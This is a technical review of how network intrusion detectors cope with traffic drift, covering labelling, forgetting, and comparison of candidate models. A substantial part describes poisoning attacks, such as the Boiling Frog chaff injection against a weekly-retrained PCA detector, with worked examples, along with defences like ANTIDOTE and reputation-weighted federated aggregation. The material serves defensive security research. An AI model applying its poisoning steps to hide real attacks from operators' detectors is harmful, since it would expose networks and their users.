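The researchers call this limit a confidence interval. A flow beyond it counts as an outlier, and the second indicator, the outlier ratio, compares how common outliers are now with how common they were before:

OR = (share of outliers in recent traffic) / (share of outliers in old traffic)

A ratio above 1 suggests drift, and the operator decides how far above 1 it must be before starting an update. The calculation needs only the centres, the limit and the old share of outliers, so the operator does not have to store old traffic, which may contain subscribers' data.

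Zha and colleagues tried this on several months of traffic from a large company in early 2026. In the group that had changed most, 0.9% of old flows were outliers (39 of 4,265), compared with 18.7% of recent ones (1,926 of 10,326), a ratio of 20.4. They also created drift in two public datasets, CICIDS-2017 and CICIDS-2018, by dividing the flows by distribution or type of attack. The highest ratios in those four tests ranged from about 6 to 297, though the group with the ratio of 297 had only one outlier among its old flows.

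All of these comparisons contained drift, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. Even without drift, the ratio would exceed 1 about half the time by chance. The researchers also set α where the ratio peaks, which makes recent traffic look as different as possible. An operator would need to test the threshold on weeks without drift before relying on it.

Even a reliable alarm is a poor guide to whether an update will help. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examined 250 alarms from other drift tests and measured how much better or worse a retrained model did afterwards. The strength of the alarm had almost no relation to the benefit (correlations of −0.01 to +0.05). The accuracy of the model in service just before the alarm was a much better guide, though measuring it takes labels. The lower that accuracy was, the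 more the update helped (correlations of −0.67 to −0.70), partly because a failing model has more room for improvement.

### Obtaining labels

The *Technical Report* (2025) on the WEB-IDS23 dataset explains why labelled traffic from real networks is scarce. Privacy rules make it almost impossible to collect packet contents, and people have to inspect the traffic by hand to label it. A signature-based detector would label it faster but would miss new attacks.

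Attacks are also hard to find. If a share π of flows is malicious, an analyst who picks flows at random has to inspect about 1/π of them to find each attack. In the network with 10 million flows and 100 attacks a day, that is 100,000 inspections per attack, or 200 million for a training set with 2,000 attack flows. In a simulation by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, concentrating on flows that had raised alerts cut the work of searching by a factor of five to eight. But most of the attacks found this way are ones the old detector already flags, so the researchers kept a separate random sample for testing.

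DriftXpert is meant to reduce labelling by sending analysts only the flows that have drifted. In the company's second month, 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows had drifted, or about 3%. The selection was much less precise on public data in which only part of the traffic had changed. Precision there, averaged over the drifted and unchanged classes, was 50%, and accuracy was 81%. If few flows had drifted, these figures imply that the method selected about a fifth of all flows, nearly all of them unchanged.

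Labels also come late. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial company whose analysts mark packets as malicious hours after the event, once they have looked into a rise in failed transactions. Methods for learning from changing data mostly assume that each label arrives with its event, which *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) calls rare in production. If labels arrive 500 events late and the traffic changes at event 5,000, every label that arrives before event 5,500 describes the old conditions. A system that updates itself in that period is learning from outdated traffic, which *DT-GOL* (2026) calls "blind adaptation".

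Shorter delays do not always help. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), they improved results on one group of data streams, but removing the delay made results much worse on a benchmark of insect-sensor readings. An operator therefore has to use its own data to measure how delay affects results. Dasari points out that training adds a further delay, during which the outdated model stays in service.

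*X-WAD* (2026) found that about 13.8% of a public dataset of web attacks had the wrong label, and that this had contributed to the detector's poor results. *SEED* (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels on Android malware detection by deliberately flipping them. The detection score on new malware fell from about 0.83 out of 1 with 10% of labels wrong to 0.56 with 40% wrong. The effect may differ for network traffic, but a detector that retrains on its own mistakes faces the same problem, even if no attacker has corrupted the training data.

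### Learning from 20 samples while the attacker adapts

With labels this hard to obtain, it matters which flows the defender labels. Rivas and colleagues studied this choice in a simulation where both attacker and defender used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The attacker altered header fields of malicious packets to make the detector classify them as harmless, while trying to keep the attack working. The defender then updated the detector, an XGBoost model, and the attacker adjusted to the new version. They alternated over 120 batches of data from CICIDS-2017 and from ACI-IoT, a 2023 dataset that imitates a home network of connected devices.

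At each turn the defender could choose among four kinds of update:

- Train on a random selection of newly labelled packets.
- Train on the packets about which the detector was least certain, a method known as active learning.
- Train on a mixture of typical and unusual packets, in order to retain older knowledge.
- Train on the detector's own confident verdicts as if they were true labels, known as pseudo-labelling.

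If accuracy exceeded a set threshold, the defender earned a reward of 10. Otherwise the reward was

R = 50 × (gain in accuracy) − 10 × (share of the training data used)

Active learning scored 0.22 on average and random selection 0.15. The mixture scored −1.47 and pseudo-labelling −4.66, though the penalty for using data may explain part of these negative scores. Two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each raised accuracy by up to 30%, apparently meaning percentage points, since accuracy in one test rose from 62–65% to 87–92%. As few as 20 random samples can reportedly be enough.

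Those gains shrank when the attacker responded. The next table shows accuracy before and after an attack, first for the original detector and then for the updated one. SAC, DDPG and PPO are learning algorithms the attacker used. The ACI-IoT figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless traffic let through.

| Dataset and attacker | Original detector | Updated detector |
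|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017, SAC | 97.1% → 64.5% | 91.9% → 78.5% |
| CICIDS-2017, DDPG | 97.5% → 64.3% | 93.7% → 77.6% |
| CICIDS-2017, PPO | 96.3% → 69.4% | 96.1% → 75.9% |
| ACI-IoT, SAC | 97.6% → 68.5% | 86.1% → 68.0% |
| ACI-IoT, DDPG | 94.6% → 69.7% | 79.6% → 66.2% |
| ACI-IoT, PPO | 93.5% → 69.5% | 85.9% → 68.4% |

On CICIDS-2017, updating raised the low point by 6 to 14 points. On ACI-IoT, updating made the detector worse. The low point fell slightly, and accuracy before the attack fell by 8 to 15 points.

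Active learning had the highest average reward, but Rivas and colleagues still recommend random samples to organisations that are short of time. Active learning selects packets whose predicted probability of being an attack is near 50%. A successful disguise, however, makes the detector confident and wrong. If the detector gives a disguised attack a 1% probability, active learning skips it and selects an ambiguous but harmless packet for labelling instead. If the detector is confident about nearly everything, too few packets qualify for a useful update.

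Random selection works less well when attacks are rare, which the simulation did not test. Its version of CICIDS-2017 has equal numbers of malicious and harmless packets, so a random sample of 20 packets contains about ten attacks. If one packet in 1,000 were malicious, 98% of such samples would contain no attacks. The simulated defender also knew the detector's true accuracy after every update, which a real defender would not. The result shows that a few well-labelled attacks can repair a detector quickly, but an operator still has to find them.

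### Training a candidate without forgetting

A neural network uses the same set of weights to recognise every attack it has learned, so training it on a new attack can make it worse at recognising old ones. This is known as catastrophic forgetting, and training won't correct it if the new data contain no examples of the old attacks.

Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, studied this using data from a six-node optical network in a laboratory. Operators use such networks to carry traffic over long distances as light in glass fibre. The six attacks were light and strong versions of two kinds of jamming, which inserts interfering light, and of polarization scrambling, which rapidly squeezes the fibre to cause transmission errors. The equipment recorded 31 measurements, such as received power and error rates,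 every minute for one day of each attack and one day of normal operation.

The detector was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. It received batches of 100 samples, with 15 attack samples for every 100 normal ones, and updated itself after each batch. Each of the six attacks ran for 200 batches in turn, and then the sequence repeated. A model trained only on the first attack still recognised it when it returned but could not adapt to the other five. The updated model learned each attack in turn, but its accuracy dropped again when an old one came back. Reversing the order of the attacks made almost no difference.

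Their remedy is to keep labelled samples of past attacks and reuse them. When balanced accuracy on a batch falls below 0.90, the method replaces some of the normal samples with stored attack samples until both make up half of the batch. For a batch of S samples with N attacks, it adds

M = S/2 − N

stored attack samples. A batch of 100 with 13 attacks would receive 37 more and lose 37 normal samples. On average, this let the detector reach its mean accuracy for each returning attack 13.5 batches sooner. At one sample a minute from a single channel, that saves more than 22 hours, though a network with 100 monitored channels would fill a batch every minute.

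Adding a second hidden layer instead brought balanced accuracy back to 0.95 about 13 batches sooner than balancing the data did. The 37% faster adaptation reported in the paper's abstract came from combining the two methods, according to its results. Balancing also depends on two things an operator may lack. Someone has to label each batch before the detector's accuracy on it is known, and the system has to recognise which old attack has returned before it can fetch the right samples. Knapińska and Furdek suggest matching new samples to the most similar stored ones.

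*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of remedy for forgetting. Replay reuses old examples, a second kind penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and a third gives each new task additional weights of its own. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues, 2026), a study by Uppsala University and Ericsson, compared such methods on traffic from connected devices. Replay performed best overall, while Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to important weights, reduced forgetting almost to zero.

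DriftXpert avoids replay, because Zha and colleagues consider it impractical to store old traffic. It keeps the first layer of the network unchanged, trains the other layers to produce internal values close to those of the old model, and averages the old and new weights:

W = β · W<sub>old</sub> + (1 − β) · W<sub>new</sub>

with β usually 0.5. It still needs correct labels for the new flows. The researchers compared it with five other methods on CICIDS-2017. The old data contained floods and password guessing, and the new data contained attacks such as port scans and botnet traffic.

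| Method | How it updates | Old attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | trains on new data only | 10% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning with a frozen layer | trains on new data only, leaves the first layer unchanged | 24% | 97% |
| OWAD | restricts changes to important weights | 80% | 36% |
| A-NIDS | adds artificial copies of old traffic | 64% | 98% |
| SSF | selects representative new samples, drops outdated ones | 99% | 57% |
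| DriftXpert | as described above | 75% | 99% |

DriftXpert has the best balance here, but Zha and colleagues overstate its performance when they say it adapts without catastrophic forgetting. The old model caught nearly all of the old attacks, while the updated model missed a quarter of them. Freezing the first layer was essential, because without it the updated model caught only 32% of the old attacks.

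On the company's traffic, the updated detector caught 96% of the old attacks and 98% of the new ones. However, it flagged 20% of the harmless flows from the earlier period, compared with 3% for the model it replaced. If those traffic patterns returned, analysts would face six times as many false alarms. A test of whether an updated detector has forgotten what it learned therefore has to include old harmless traffic as well as old attacks.

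Retaining old knowledge can also make a detector perform worse when the old conditions do not return. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested a method that retrained on half old and half new data. It did worse than training on new data alone in all three of their datasets, but in a stricter repetition the loss was clear in only one. It makes sense for operators to keep a small labelled archive that covers every known type of attack and the main patterns of harmless traffic, and to discard most old routine data. How much of the archive to use in each update depends on how likely the old attacks are to return.

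### Comparing the candidate with the model in service

Suppose an operator scores each model in the week it was trained. The attacks are floods, which are easy to catch, and slow scans, which are hard to catch. Last week there were 100 of each, and this week there are 180 floods and 20 slow scans.

| Model and week | Floods caught | Slow scans caught | All attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, last week | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 77.5% |
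| Candidate, this week | 162 of 180 | 11 of 20 | 86.5% |
| Old model, this week | 171 of 180 | 12 of 20 | 91.5% |

The candidate is worse than the old model at detecting both floods and slow scans. It catches 90% of floods where the old model catches 95%, and 55% of slow scans where the old model catches 60%. It seems nine points better only because this week's attacks were easier. The last row shows this by comparing both models on the same attacks.

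Fernández-Barrios and colleagues built such a test into the update cycle. After an alarm, the system trains a candidate and draws a small labelled sample P, the probe, with 16 attacks and 16 harmless flows from the current traffic. Both models classify the probe, and the candidate h′ replaces the model in service h only if

BA(h′, P) ≥ BA(h, P) + ε

where BA is balanced accuracy and ε is the advantage the operator requires. The researchers mostly set ε to 0. A stricter version also rejects ties.

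They derive the right value of ε from costs. If a replacement costs λ<sub>U</sub>, each error costs λ<sub>e</sub>, and the model will judge N flows before the next decision, the candidate should be better by at least

ε* = λ<sub>U</sub> / (λ<sub>e</sub> · N)

If replacing a model does as much harm as 1,000 errors, and the candidate will classify 100,000 flows, its error rate must be at least one percentage point lower to justify the switch. This calculation excludes the resources used to train the candidate, because the operator has already spent them. A probe of 32 flows is too small to measure a one-point difference, since a single flow changes balanced accuracy by about three points. In one analysis, 23% of the candidates that passed the test later did worse than the models they replaced.

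The study used port scans from CICIDS-2017 and reconnaissance and scanning attacks from two other public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. All update policies faced identical traffic, so differences in test data could not affect the results, but differences in how each model was produced still could. The researchers initially found that replacing the model after every alarm could do serious harm, lowering balanced accuracy on ToN-IoT by 4.95 points compared with never updating.

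They traced the harm to two disadvantages of the candidates. One was that the candidates had to use the scaling computed for the old model's training data. A detector rescales its features before using them, for example so that each has an average of zero. When each candidate computed its own scaling, the loss of 4.95 points on ToN-IoT became a gain of 1.03.

The candidates had also been trained on only 512 flows per class, compared with 2,000 for the old model. To isolate this effect, the researchers kept the traffic constant and proposed replacements at random times, so no update could bring a real benefit. The table shows the average change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never updating.

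| Dataset | 512 flows per class, always replace | 512 flows per class, strict test | 2,000 flows per class, always replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017 | −1.70 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Candidates trained on little data were worse, and the test prevented most of the damage. With equal amounts of data, the candidates did no harm on average, so there was none for the test to prevent. When the traffic did drift, candidates trained on 2,000 flows per class beat those trained on 512 by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The comparisons matter more than the absolute scores, because the detectors were not good enough for real use, with false-positive rates of about 28% on two of the datasets.

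An operator should therefore check how a candidate was built before trusting its score, good or bad. This matters most for a telecom operator that responds to an alarm by retraining on the few recent attacks it has labelled, because such a candidate resembles the 512-flow version. Labelling a 32-flow probe takes much less work than labelling the 2,976 additional training flows that the larger version needs. But random sampling may not produce a usable probe. When 1% of flows were attacks, two thirds of random 32-flow probes contained none, and the test no longer protected against harmful updates.

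### Replacing the model or keeping it

The harm appeared only in artificial streams. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also ran 13 experiments on traffic in its original time order, and replacing the model after every alarm never did worse than leaving it unchanged. In several of these experiments, the old model had failed almost completely because the later days contained attacks it had never seen. A model trained on Wednesday's traffic had a balanced accuracy of 52% on Friday's, about the same as guessing. Replacing it after every alarm added 35 percentage points. When candidates first had to pass the 32-label test, the gain was only 28 points, because the test rejected or delayed useful ones. The researchers suspect that the probe, which came from somewhat older traffic, no longer represented the current attacks.

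The strict test did better than always replacing the model when the old model was still working. On UNSW-NB15, where the old model had a balanced accuracy of 83%, always replacing it added 8 points, while the strict test added 11 with far fewer replacements. This suggests replacing a detector quickly once it has clearly failed, but requiring stronger evidence while it still works. In either case, the operator should keep the previous version ready, because a candidate that is better on average can still miss something important. The researchers recommend a similar procedure, but they did not test all of it together, and they assumed that no attacker was manipulating the alarms, the training data or the probe.

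An operator can also try to build a detector that needs fewer updates. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, select features that change little over time before they train the detector. Many of these features describe who connects to whom. A scan has to contact many machines or services, so its pattern of connections is harder to disguise than the size of its packets. On the UGR16 traffic dataset, the selected features scored 0.60 in the final test period on the researchers' measure of how well detection holds up, compared with 0.38 for ordinary flow features. Such a detector would still need updates for attacks that leave no unusual pattern of connections.

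### How far public datasets represent an operator's traffic

Much of this evidence comes from CICIDS-2017, which contains five days of traffic from July 2017. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists errors that users have found in it and related datasets, including duplicate packets, wrongly assembled flows and wrong labels. An earlier dataset from the same institute came from a test network with 21 Windows workstations. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used a corrected version of CICIDS-2017 and removed duplicates and flows with contradictory labels. That left 1.7 million flows, of which about 16% were attacks. Only 104 were web attacks and 11 were attacks on Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in encryption software, so a few flows can noticeably change a detector's score on either group.

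Duplicates are a particular problem when comparing models, because a candidate may be tested on flows it has already seen in training. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that between 11% and 36% of the flows in their three datasets repeated the features of another flow. When they prevented identical flows from appearing in more than one role, such as training and testing, the larger training set's advantage on ToN-IoT was 0.38 points, down from 1.00 in the earlier run. The two runs used different random samples, so the duplicates may not explain the whole difference.

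*MAWIFlow Benchmark* (2025) uses real traffic recorded on a trans-Pacific link in January 2011, 2016 and 2021. Detectors built from decision trees did well within one period but much worse across periods, a decline that a five-day dataset cannot show. However, *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020) explains that the traffic's labels come from automatic anomaly classifiers and may be wrong, so a high score on this benchmark means agreement with those classifiers, including their mistakes.

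None of these datasets contains the signalling messages or radio KPIs of a mobile network. The optical measurements are closest to a telecom operator's own telemetry. They come from real equipment, but in a six-node laboratory where each attack lasted a day. The company traffic used for DriftXpert is recent and experts checked its labels, but its attacks target web services. The studies are good evidence of how an update can go wrong, because the same mistakes are possible with any data, but their percentages are a much weaker guide to how often an operator's updates would fail.

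## Poisoning a backbone detector that retrains every week

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues assumed that no attacker was manipulating a detector's training data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley and Intel had dropped that assumption years earlier. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), they poisoned a detector that retrained every week on traffic from Abilene, a research backbone linking cities across the United States. This showed early and clearly that an attacker can exploit retraining itself. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) gives the fullest account of the experiments.

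### How the detector works

Abilene had 12 sites and 15 two-way links between them. Each site also had one link for traffic entering the backbone and one for traffic leaving it, which makes 54 one-way links in all. The operator measured the traffic on every link in five-minute intervals, or 2,016 times a week.

The detector looks for floods that travel from one site to another. It has only the total traffic on each link, not the traffic on each of the 144 possible routes, so a flood can go unnoticed in the total on a busy link. But the loads on many links normally rise and fall together, because a few large routes dominate the traffic, and a flood disturbs this pattern. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation in all 54 measurements.

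Write y for the 54 measurements at one moment, ȳ for their average over the training week, and P for the matrix whose four columns are these directions. The detector removes the part of y − ȳ that the four directions explain and keeps the residual

r = (I − PPᵀ)(y − ȳ)

where I is the identity matrix. It raises an alarm when ‖r‖², the squared length of the residual, exceeds a threshold. The autoencoder described earlier works in the same way, except that it compresses the data with a neural network.

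Because normal traffic drifts, the detector relearns P, ȳ and the threshold from the latest week. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, point out that this assumes training data without malicious traffic. PCA is also easy to influence. It chooses the first direction as the unit vector w that maximises

Σ<sub>t</sub> (wᵀ(y<sub>t</sub> − ȳ))²

The detector squares each measurement's distance from the average, so a measurement twice as far away counts four times as much. A few bursts of traffic can therefore change the direction that the detector learns.

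### How extra traffic hides a later flood

A network with two links and one learned direction shows the effect. In a clean week, half the measurements are quiet, with 40 units of traffic on each link, and half are busy, with 60 on each. The average is (50, 50), and the traffic varies along the direction (1, 1). If an attacker adds 20 units to the first link only at busy times, the busy measurements become (80, 60), the average becomes (60, 50), and the learned direction tilts to (2, 1).

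The following week the attacker stops adding traffic and sends a flood of 20 units over the first link. The table shows the squared residual for a detector trained on each version of the earlier week. The alarm threshold is 150.

| Measurement | Trained on the clean week | Trained on the poisoned week |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (40, 40) | 0 | 0 |
| Busy (60, 60) | 0 | 80 |
| Quiet with flood (60, 40) | 200 | 80 |
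| Busy with flood (80, 60) | 200 | 0 |

The poisoned detector never catches the flood, although the clean one catches it whenever it occurs. At busy times the flood fits the learned pattern because it looks just like the traffic the attacker added during training. The poisoned detector also raises no false alarms on harmless traffic, so the operator has no obvious reason to suspect it.

### The attack on Abilene

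In the experiments, the attacker controlled one site, through either its router or machines connected to it, and wanted to flood another site from there. During the training week, the attacker sent useless traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The attacker could add traffic but could not delay other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that the detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data. Chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled this false-negative rate, and a 10% traffic increase raised the rate to 24%. These traffic increases apply only to the links along the poisoned route, about 4.5 on average, so traffic across the whole backbone rose by a much smaller percentage.

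Nelson's thesis reports a slightly larger effect and compares attackers with different knowledge. An attacker who added chaff at random did worst. One who could see the traffic at their own site, and added more chaff when it was busy, raised the rate from 3.67% to 28% with 10% extra traffic. Nelson also simulated an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which no real attacker could know. This attacker raised the rate to 38% with 10% extra traffic and above 90% with 30%, but still did best by putting all the chaff on the route of the later flood, so the attacker has to choose that route in advance.

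For these figures, the researchers trained the detector on one week of August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes in each of the 2,016 intervals, for a total of 290,304 floods per test. They chose these two weeks because the detector missed the fewest floods in them. On clean data, only the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles were very vulnerable, but poisoning made most routes vulnerable.

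Changing the threshold did not help. With 20% extra traffic, the detector was close to random guessing at every threshold, because any setting that caught more floods also flagged more harmless traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues report that learning more than four directions did not help either.

The exact rates depend on how the researchers set up the test. Every simulated flood had the same size, whichever route it took. The real traffic was unlabelled, so the researchers estimated false alarms by treating measurements close to a smoothed version of the traffic as harmless. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had also found, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, that the original detector was difficult to tune on Abilene and on Geant, a European backbone, even without an attacker. A better detector might miss fewer floods before any poisoning, but any method that fits squared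 deviations gives extreme training data too much influence.

### Spreading the change over several weeks

An operator can remove flagged measurements before retraining, but an attacker can get around this by adding traffic gradually. In the two-link example, the filter would stop an attacker who adds all 20 units at once, because the poisoned busy measurement (80, 60) has a squared residual of 200 under the clean detector. If the attacker adds only 10 units in the first week, the busy measurement is (70, 60), with a squared residual of 50, so it stays in the training data and tilts the learned direction to (3, 2). In the second week the attacker adds the full 20 units. Under the retrained detector, (80, 60) has a squared residual of only about 31, so the attacker reaches the same poisoned model without setting off an alarm.

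The researchers named their gradual poisoning attack Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice water warming slowly. They increased the traffic on the attacked links by a fixed percentage each week. Before each retraining, the detector discarded the traffic it had flagged. After three weeks, it missed half of all floods with 5% weekly growth and more than 70% with 15% growth. Even with 2% growth, it missed more than half after ten weeks. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff, the traffic added to poison it. At 15% it rejected more at first, but after a month of poisoning its rejection rate had fallen to the level seen in the slower attacks.

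*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes this as a trade-off in which the attacker needs much less chaff but a moderately longer attack. A one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to hide half the floods, while the slow attack needed weekly steps of only 5%. But Nelson defines growth as the weekly rise in average traffic on the attacked links, so three 5% steps compound to about 16%. Over the three weeks, the attacker may therefore send more chaff in total than in the one-week attack. The advantage of the slow attack is that each week looks much like the one before, although an operator who compared the third week with traffic from before the attack could still notice the rise.

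The attacker also has to keep access for longer, choose the target weeks ahead and keep paying for the traffic. This approach suits an attack timed for a known event, such as an election, better than one that exploits a sudden opportunity. The operator has more time to discover the compromised site for some unrelated reason.

The multi-week results come from simulated traffic with daily and weekly cycles but no long-term drift. The researchers had six months of real data, but the detector often performed badly on it from one week to the next, even without poisoning. They argue that an attack that works under stable conditions would probably work under harder ones too. Real drift would help hide the chaff, but it would also change the detector in ways the attacker could not plan for. The three-week figure is therefore better evidence that slow poisoning can work than that it would take three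 weeks on a real backbone.

### A more robust way to learn

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested three poisoning schemes and built a defence. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, still learns a few directions and measures the residual, but it uses statistics that extreme values can hardly affect. Instead of the variance, it looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation:

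MAD = median(|z<sub>i</sub> − median(z)|)

where the z<sub>i</sub> are the positions of the measurements along a direction. For the values 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1. If an attacker turns the last value into 90, the standard deviation jumps to 18, but the MAD is still 1. To move the MAD as far as they like, an attacker has to control half of the data.

ANTIDOTE also replaces the average measurement with a form of median and calculates its alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the residuals. The original threshold assumed normally distributed residuals, but large residuals were more common on Abilene than a normal distribution predicts. ANTIDOTE therefore uses the Laplace distribution, which allows for more of them.

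At any given level of chaff, attacks succeeded about half as often against ANTIDOTE as against the original detector. With 10% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE kept a good balance between missed floods and false alarms, and outperformed the original on most routes. In the slow attacks with 1% or 2% growth a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. With faster growth, the attack succeeded for a few weeks, then became less effective as the chaff increased and ANTIDOTE excluded more of it from the training data as abnormal.

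Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse at detection than the original detector. It searches for good directions step by step because the exact solution can't be computed efficiently.

ANTIDOTE gives only partial protection. Halving the 28% rate still leaves it at 14%, almost four times the rate on clean data. Random chaff worked as well against ANTIDOTE as against the original detector, though its effect was small in both cases. Nelson explains that random chaff shifts about half of the measurements by the same amount, which makes the original and shifted patterns hard to tell apart. The all-knowing attacker's attack was the least effective, but the researchers had designed it against ordinary PCA. They did not test an attack designed against ANTIDOTE and left the worst case as an open question. Since other defences have failed against attacks designed for them, an operator should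 not treat these results as an upper limit on the damage.

### Why a water plant's detector was harder to poison

Other detectors may resist poisoning much better. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison autoencoders that monitored industrial sensors, using data from a small working water treatment plant in Singapore. The plant recorded 51 sensor readings and machine states every second. They selected ten attacks that falsified a reading, for example by reporting a low water level so that a full tank would overflow.

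The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule, and could feed it false readings over many rounds. The detector retrained only on data that had not set off an alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai used two methods to generate the false readings. One moved the readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack, and the other calculated how each false reading would affect the trained model.

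Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. When the researchers weakened the attacks, they could hide four. Adding two related sensors to the model made poisoning impossible for three of these. The fourth needed no poisoning because the error was already below the alarm threshold, and a lower threshold stopped it. In separate tests on artificial signals, hiding the largest change possible took more poisoned samples than there were original training samples.

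Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical laws protect the detector. A tank's water level depends on what flows in and out, so a false level is hard to hide from a model that tracks both. They also suggest that their models had too few parameters to learn to treat an attack as normal without losing accuracy on normal data. A neural network alone does not guarantee protection, because an autoencoder with only linear layers, trained to minimise squared error, learns the same directions as PCA.

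The two studies also measured success differently. The Abilene study counted how many floods the detector missed on average, and an attacker could benefit from a partial effect. The water plant study counted an attack as successful only if it caused no alarm at all and the poisoned detector raised no false alarms on clean data. It also left out five attacks because the sensors involved behaved differently in the training and test periods and the model could not predict them well. Retraining matters most for such drifting sensors, so the results offer little evidence about the hardest cases.

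Telecom traffic is more like Abilene's traffic than a water plant's measurements, because no physical law fixes how much data a customer sends, and a large increase may be legitimate. Some radio measurements do depend on each other, so a detector that checks them together may make false values harder to hide. But an attacker in Open RAN may be able to falsify several measurements at once. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of Open RAN data, lists false measurements from compromised equipment and poisoned training data among the threats.

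### Drift made by an attacker

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) gives a more general description of attacks on detectors that keep learning. It uses the term "adversarial concept drift" for attacks that inject false data resembling a real change. Its taxonomy distinguishes attacks that poison individual examples from those that inject a whole false concept, which is a consistent set of examples that together look like a new state of the network.

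The false data can make a model adapt to a change that never happened, which could lead an operator to discard a good detector. It can also slow the model's adaptation to a real change, which would keep an outdated detector in service.

Many drift monitors start collecting recent examples at the first warning, and the replacement model learns from those examples. An attacker who triggers a false alarm may therefore also supply the training data. The Abilene attack did not need an alarm, because the detector retrained every week. The slow version of the attack imitated incremental drift, which retraining is supposed to adapt to.

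Korycki and Krawczyk say that existing monitors cannot distinguish adversarial drift from real drift. They built one that learns to reconstruct the data stream and treats a rise in reconstruction error as a sign of drift. It limits the influence of corrupted examples during training, so that a few of them cannot change its baseline for normal data. They report that it resisted poisoning well whether labels were plentiful or scarce. But if an attacker imitates a real change perfectly, no test on the data alone can tell the two apart. An operator would need other evidence, such as a record of software upgrades or a list of new customers whose traffic explains the change.

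A strict filter on training data can also reject real changes, as the Berkeley group found in a second experiment, on an email spam filter. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein reports that poisoning 1% of the training messages made the spam filter reject 40% of legitimate mail. The group's defence tested each new message on a trial filter and excluded messages that harmed it. This stopped a broad range of these attacks, but Nelson reports that the share of legitimate mail the spam filter accepted fell from 98% to 95%. The defence also needed a lot of computation and could reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam. A network detector that screens its training data in a similar way might also be slow to learn a new attack.

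### Detectors that many sites train together

In federated learning, several sites train one model without sharing their data. Each site, called a client, trains a copy on its own traffic and sends the resulting weights to a server, which combines them and returns the shared model for another round. The method appeals to telecom operators because subscribers' data stay on site. But the server cannot inspect the training data, so a compromised site can train on false labels or send false weights.

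A plain average offers little protection against a malicious client. If nine honest clients send the value 1 for some weight and a malicious one sends −11, the average is −0.2, so one client in ten has changed the sign of the shared weight. The median of the ten values would still be 1, and most defences use some version of this idea.

In *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025) of the University of Oulu tested a simple model that labels each record as an attack or as harmless, using more than 3 million records from a private 5G dataset. Some simulated clients reversed their labels, added noise to their weights, reversed and amplified their updates, or planted a backdoor. Others acted as Sybils, several clients controlled by one attacker.

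Their defence, HRA, first calculates a reference model w<sub>ref</sub>, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' weights. It then measures how far each client's weights w<sub>j</sub> are from it:

Δ<sub>j</sub> = ‖w<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>ref</sub>‖

A client within a lower limit gets a score φ<sub>j</sub> of 1, a client beyond an upper limit gets 0, and the score falls in a straight line between the two limits. The server also keeps a reputation s<sub>j</sub> for each client and updates it after every round:

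s<sub>j</sub> ← ρ · s<sub>j</sub> + (1 − ρ) · φ<sub>j</sub>

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly reputations change. Each client's influence on the shared model is proportional to s<sub>j</sub> · φ<sub>j</sub>. For example, if ρ is 0.9 and a client with a perfect reputation scores 0 for ten rounds, its reputation falls to 0.35. It has no influence during those rounds, and even if it then sends a normal update, that update counts for much less than an honest client's.

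The table shows the accuracy of the shared model on the 5G data under attack.

| Method | How the server combines the clients' weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | drops the highest and lowest values, averages the rest | 22.85% |
| Krum | uses the one client closest to its neighbours | 23.73% |
| Median | takes the median of each weight | 71.24% |
| HRA, reputation only | ignores the distance score | 78.52% |
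| HRA, distance only | ignores past behaviour | 84.77% |
| Bulyan | selects clients much as Krum does, then trims | 96.15% |
| HRA | uses distance and reputation | 98.66% |

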